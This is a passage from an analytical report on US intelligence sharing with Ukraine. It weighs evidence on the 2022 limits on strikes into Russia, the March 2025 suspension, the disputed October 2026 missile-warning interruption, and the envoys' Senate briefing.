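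US support for the energy strikes was inconsistent. The US had threatened Ukraine over the refinery strikes by October 2026, when *Energy is upending Ukraine peace talks. Our experts explain why* (Walla, 2026) covered a newly announced "energy ceasefire" and a US-Russian diesel deal.

### Was the caution necessary?

The officials who wrote the ban in 2022 feared that the war might spread to new territory, including NATO countries, or that Russia might turn to more destructive weapons, including tactical nuclear ones.

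They had some evidence for the second fear. In October 2022 the US intercepted a message in which General Sergei Surovikin, who commanded Russian forces in Ukraine, indicated that Russia might have to use a tactical nuclear weapon to stop Ukrainian troops from crossing the Dnieper river and heading for Crimea. Jones writes that US intelligence had put the chance of nuclear use at 5 to 10 percent, and that analysts feared it would rise to 50 percent if Russian defences collapsed. The Ukrainian advance ended at the river.

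The estimate was alarming, but it concerned a Russian defeat in occupied Ukraine, not strikes on Russia. It supports general caution in 2022 more than it supports a rule that treated strikes across the border as the main danger.

Russia reacted to some of the later steps. On 21 November 2024, days after the first ATACMS strikes on its territory, it fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin said in a televised address that this was a response to strikes with American and British missiles. The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, so the launch was also a warning to the West.

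The energy campaign brought more retaliation against Ukraine. *Ukraine's Pulverizing Long-Range Strike Campaign* (Kofman and Wiley, 2026) reports that both sides had stepped up their long-range strikes on energy and logistics by July 2026. On 22 August Putin accused Ukraine of "letting the genie out of the bottle" by attacking Russia's economy, and said Ukraine had "received a response".

*As pressure mounts on Putin, Russia is escalating against Ukraine's allies* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that Putin was stepping up hostile acts short of war against European countries to deprive Ukraine of their support. The Wall Street Journal and Politico reported that Ratcliffe went to Moscow partly to warn Russia against attacking NATO countries, particularly the Baltic states. Trump denied this and called the trip "semi-routine", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin planned to meet with CIA director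 but decided against it* (2026).

None of these accounts describes an open Russian attack on the US. Jones mentions Russian plots against US military personnel, and arson and bombing plots against American and European facilities, but does not link them to particular changes in the border rule.

Critics of the ban can point to this record. Robert Farley, a political scientist, argued in 2022 that a Russian army already struggling against Ukraine had no interest in fighting the US and NATO too. US officials at NATO headquarters also came to fear escalation less, because Russia made clear that it did not distinguish between kinds of Western military support. If Russia treated all support alike, the US gained little by limiting one kind.

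The record can't show what would have happened if the US had supplied targets in Russia from the start. The US usually took a small step, watched the reaction and then decided whether to go further. Janice Gross Stein, a political scientist whom Jones cites, calls this "learning by doing". Russia may have held back partly because each change was small, or because the US made changes only once they looked safer. Jones thinks the approach reduced risk, but also that each extension raised it.

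Luck could also explain the outcome. If the US had taken five steps, each with a 10 percent chance of provoking a direct Russian attack, the chance of avoiding an attack would still have been about 59 percent (0.9^5). The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, but a risk that size would be very serious for a government facing a nuclear power.

The case for caution was therefore stronger in 2022 than in 2025. In 2022 the US had a specific nuclear warning and little experience of how Russia would react. By the time Trump approved help with the energy strikes, Ukraine had already attacked Toropets and fired American missiles into Russia, and Russia had not openly attacked the US in response. This gave Washington much better grounds for taking further steps, though they were still not safe, especially for Ukraine and its European neighbours.

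## The March 2025 suspension and the later threats to cut Ukraine off

The Biden administration sometimes withheld intelligence from Ukraine, largely because it worried about Russia's reaction. The Trump administration suspended intelligence sharing in March 2025 to pressure Ukraine and reportedly threatened to do so again in November 2025 and October 2026.

### From the Oval Office quarrel to the ceasefire offer

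On Friday 28 February 2025, Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters in the Oval Office, which delayed a deal on Ukrainian minerals. On Monday the US halted military aid. Trump said on Tuesday that Zelensky had written to him offering to negotiate. The next day, 5 March, Ratcliffe confirmed on Fox Business that the US had also paused intelligence sharing, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail.

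The US lifted both halts on 11 March, after Ukraine told American negotiators in Saudi Arabia that it was open to a 30-day ceasefire if Russia agreed to one too. *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (Okrainec, 2025) dates the start of the suspension to 3 March. That fits the account of a Ukrainian officer in Kursk who last received an American coordinate for a long-range drone strike that day, as quoted in the Daily Herald's *US pauses sharing intelligence Ukraine uses for strikes on Russia*.

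The US may have cut some intelligence earlier. A second Ukrainian officer, familiar with HIMARS operations, said that at least one launch group had gone about a month without coordinates for targets more than about 40 miles behind the front. If so, the cuts began in early February, well before the quarrel. This is only one person's account, and the administration did not give a start date that would confirm or contradict it.

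Ratcliffe said Trump wanted to know that Zelensky was serious about peace, and predicted the pause would "go away". Mike Waltz, then national security adviser, told Fox News that if negotiations moved forward and some "confidence building measures" were on the table, "the president will take a hard look at lifting this pause". "We have to know that both sides are sincerely negotiating," he added. Both men's remarks appear in the Associated Press report *Trump Administration Also Pauses Flow of Intelligence to Ukraine* (2025).

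Neither man mentioned a fear of becoming a party to the conflict, and the way the suspension ended makes that motive unlikely. Ukraine's offer did not change the legal effect of passing on the coordinates of a Russian command post, so if the US had thought on 5 March that such help might make it a party, it would have had the same reason to think so on 11 March.

The suspension punished only Ukraine, although Waltz had spoken of "both sides". Putin was still demanding, among other things, that Ukraine withdraw from four regions Russia had annexed but did not fully control.

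### What stopped

The administration did not specify what it had cut. One source told Reuters that the US had halted "everything", including targeting data for strikes on Russian forces. Another said the cut was only partial but could not give details.

The differing accounts of the pause may describe the same order. A person familiar with the pause told the Daily Herald that the US had stopped all sharing except what Ukraine needed for "force protection", meaning protecting its troops under attack. Officials could call that a partial halt or, loosely, a halt to "everything". A US defence official confirmed that most sharing through military channels had stopped.

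The US almost certainly stopped sharing targeting intelligence. Ukrainian officials said that US spy agencies were no longer supplying data for strikes with American weapons or with Ukraine's own long-range drones, and the officer in Kursk, a recipient of the intelligence, described the same loss.

It is less clear whether the US kept sending missile warnings. An exception for troops under attack might not have covered civilians in Kyiv. A Just Security article at the time expressed hope that the administration had exempted warnings of imminent strikes, without confirming that it had. Ukraine might also have received some American intelligence through allies, although a spokesman for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, would not confirm whether Britain was still passing it on.

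### Effects on the battlefield

A former US official described the help Ukraine stood to lose. The US had often supplied complete "strike packages" for longer-range missile and drone attacks, while it gave more general daily guidance for shorter-range weapons. It also helped Ukraine recognise decoys and jamming. The official said Ukraine could continue long-range strikes without this help but would be "a little bit firing into the blind".

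Long-range strikes were therefore likely to suffer most. The HIMARS officer said these strikes had forced Russia to move its supply hubs hundreds of miles from the front. The officer expected Russia to bring the hubs closer again and speed up its assaults. Mykola Bielieskov, of Ukraine's National Institute for Strategic Studies, expected Ukraine to have less time to react to missile attacks and potentially more casualties.

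Other factors suggested a smaller effect. Ukraine had few ATACMS left to fire, so it lost little by being unable to aim them. Rob Lee, a fellow at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, noted that the front had recently stabilised and that Ukraine had better stockpiles after a rush of deliveries at the end of Biden's term. Commercial satellite images could replace some of the missing intelligence, though Bielieskov said only military satellites could pinpoint missile launches.

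Most of these were forecasts made on the day Ratcliffe confirmed the suspension. Okrainec, writing in April, concluded that the suspension had significantly reduced Ukraine's ability to make precision strikes and track Russian movements, and that it did more immediate harm than the reduction in American weapons. Okrainec gives no count of cancelled strikes or additional losses. The suspension's effect in Kursk is hard to isolate because Ukrainian forces were already struggling to hold their ground there. There is good evidence that Ukraine lost the coordinates, but much less evidence of how much damage the loss did in roughly a week.

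### Was it good leverage?

The administration defended the pause by saying it would be short and would help bring about peace talks. "If you want to end wars you have to talk to both sides," Trump told Congress on 4 March. Ukraine offered a ceasefire within about a week, and even before then Reuters judged that the pressure seemed to have worked.

The US had cut off weapons at the same time, so it's hard to know how much the loss of intelligence contributed. The ceasefire also needed Russia's consent, and suspending help to Ukraine gave Russia no new reason to agree. Just Security argued that the suspension would reduce the pressure on Moscow, since Ukraine would find it harder to attack Russian forces.

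Its other criticisms concerned harm to the US. Ukraine collects intelligence on Russia that the US can't easily get elsewhere, and might share less of it if it trusted the US less. US allies might do the same. Governments usually suspend sharing because a partner leaks secrets or uses the intelligence to abuse human rights, and earlier administrations of both parties had been careful not to use it as a bargaining chip. Okrainec reports that the other Five Eyes members, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, were reassessing their intelligence-sharing arrangements with the US.

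Just Security also warned that if Ukraine had a less clear picture of its targets, it could accidentally hit civilians or provoke Russia. The Biden administration had withheld intelligence to avoid escalation, but doing so could also risk escalation.

### The threats of November 2025 and October 2026

In November 2025 the administration threatened to suspend aid unless Ukraine accepted a peace framework by Thanksgiving, 27 November. Bloomberg Government's *Cutoff of US Intelligence Could Harm Ukraine More Than Arms Halt* (2025) warned that losing the intelligence could hurt Ukraine more than losing the weapons. Europe had already filled some of the gaps in weapons, and American intelligence had been crucial to Ukraine's ability to withstand the invasion. The demand was also harsher than in March, when Ukraine had only to show that it would negotiate, not accept a particular set of terms.

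Any cut that followed can't have lasted, since senators of both parties said in August 2026 that Ukraine's access to intelligence had improved.

In October 2026 two US envoys, Steve Witkoff and Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner, demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries. They met a Ukrainian delegation on 9 October for about six hours at Witkoff's golf club near Miami. Officials from Britain, France, Germany, the EU and NATO joined the talks, according to h.ua's *Miami talks* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of press reports.

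Accounts differ on how openly the US envoys threatened Ukraine. Axios, citing a Ukrainian official, reported that the US had warned Ukraine it could cut off intelligence if the refinery strikes continued, according to NV's *U.S. warned Ukraine on intelligence sharing over refinery strikes at Miami talks* (2026). In the New York Times account, as summarized by the Russian broadcaster BFM, the envoys only reminded the Ukrainians that America was helping them with intelligence, and the Ukrainians took this as a threat.

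The envoys offered nothing in return for a halt. They said the US was already doing a lot for Ukraine and "should not have to make a trade", according to another article on the Times report, NV's *U.S. demands Ukraine halts strike on Russian refineries; offers no concessions* (2026).

The pressure then became more explicit. On 11 October Trump announced an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine without telling Kyiv in advance. Russia struck a power plant in Kharkiv within hours. *US threatens to cut intel sharing with Ukraine* (Rushton, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian official who said the Americans had "called all the top military officials with threats". The threats were to end intelligence sharing and PURL, the scheme through which NATO members buy American weapons for Ukraine. Pavlo Palisa, a deputy head of Zelensky's office, confirmed to the Financial Times that he had received threats.

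A US official denied that anyone had made threats, and a NATO official told Politico there were "no signs" that Washington intended to carry them out. The denial is hard to believe, at least for the days after Miami, because Palisa spoke on the record, Zelensky confirmed the threats on 14 October, and several newsrooms had similar accounts. The NATO official could still have been right about Washington's intentions.

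The demand also reversed American policy. A year earlier the US had been helping Ukraine attack refineries, and some people involved said it had set the priority targets, according to Ukrainska Pravda's summary (2025) of a Financial Times report. US officials have always said that Ukraine alone decides what to target. Under such a threat Ukraine would still formally make that decision, but a commander who could lose all American intelligence by hitting a refinery would not be choosing freely.

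### The missing missile warnings

The dispute then shifted from US threats to US actions. Murdoch (2026) reports in *US continues sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Trump says amid Russia deal backlash* that on 13 October Zelensky said Ukraine had received no warning before Russia launched five ballistic missiles and more than 100 drones. A later h.ua timeline says that on the night of 13–14 October the US gave no warning at first but warned Ukraine before the next three waves.

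Zelensky said on 14 October that sharing was continuing, but in an NBC interview broadcast on 18 October, he said the US had blocked it for a time and later "de-blocked" it. "Now it works," he said, in remarks quoted by KSL's *US resumes intelligence-sharing with Ukraine after pause, Zelenskiy says*. His office said the interruption lasted three days, according to h.ua. Zelensky added that Ukraine worked with dozens of countries on intelligence but got data on Russian ballistic missile launches only from the US.

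Washington denied that it had paused intelligence sharing. On 13 October, Trump said the US was still sharing intelligence (Ruberry, *US is still sharing intel with Kyiv, Trump says*, 2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who as a senator in 2022 had urged the US to share more with Ukraine, rejected Zelensky's account on 19 October. "There's been no pause," he said, in a Reuters quotation carried by EconoTimes (*Rubio Disputes Zelenskyy’s Account of Ukraine Intelligence Pause*, 2026). A headline the next day framed the denial around what the US had ordered (Arcand, *'No Such Changes' Were Ordered to Hurt Ukrainian Intelligence Sharing, Rubio Explains*, 2026).

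A reporter in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, asked Rubio about a new Ukrainian complaint that no warning had come before missiles hit Kyiv the previous night. Rubio would not comment on that attack, but he mentioned a software problem with Ukraine's early-warning system a few nights earlier, which US European Command had examined. EconoTimes notes that the State Department transcript does not connect this problem to the interruption Zelensky described. The transcript also does not contain the "no pause" remark.

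Both governments could be partly right, since a software fault could have kept warnings from reaching Ukraine without anyone in Washington ordering a pause. On one night Ukraine missed the first warning but received the next three, which looks more like an unreliable system than a complete cut-off. The complaint about Kyiv also came just after Zelensky had said that the sharing was working again, so at least some failures may have been unrelated to the alleged block.

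The timing, however, suggests deliberate US pressure, since the warnings failed within days of a threat to end intelligence sharing. At about the same time, SpaceX restricted Ukraine's use of Starshield, the military version of its Starlink satellite service, without notice. Zelensky said Ukraine believed this was a response to a message from the US government. Starshield carries communications rather than intelligence, so the restriction doesn't show that the US blocked warnings, but it made deliberate pressure seem more plausible.

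Zelensky had reason to blame Washington for the missed warnings, and Rubio had reason to deny responsibility. Some warnings probably failed to arrive, but the public evidence does not show whether the US stopped them on purpose.

Ukraine reportedly lost missile warnings, but neither Zelensky's published remarks nor his office's statements establish whether it also stopped receiving targeting intelligence.

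If the missile warnings were all that stopped in October 2026, that was nearly the reverse of March 2025, when the US withheld targeting data but reportedly made an exception for defence. Stopping the warnings could have protected Russian refineries only indirectly, since Ukraine doesn't need missile warnings to attack them. The warnings would still give the US powerful leverage, because Ukraine has no other source for them.

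### The envoys' claim to the Senate

On 1 December 2026, Witkoff and Kushner gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a classified briefing on the peace talks, their first to members of Congress on the subject. They told senators that the US had not stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Witkoff and Kushner brief the Senate on Russia–Ukraine peace talks* (2026), which cites US reporters. According to Andrew Desiderio of Punchbowl News, quoted in Kelty's *Senators 'snap' at Jared Kushner in closed-door briefing* (2026), they said the US had "never stopped".

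Taken literally, Witkoff's claim is false, because the CIA director had confirmed the March 2025 suspension on television. The Ukrainian news site ForUA reports that Witkoff meant only the period since November 2025, when he began working on Ukraine. That period excludes the suspension but includes the disputed days of October 2026, so even the narrower claim is true only if Rubio's denial was true.

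Senator Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the committee's leading Democrat, objected sharply to the claim. ForUA attributes her reaction to the reports of a halt during the period Witkoff meant. Before the meeting, Shaheen had criticised its secrecy in a statement quoted in *Jared Kushner blasted for taking nearly 2 years to brief senate* (Curran, 2026). She said that the American people deserved transparency and that a classified briefing alone "falls woefully short".
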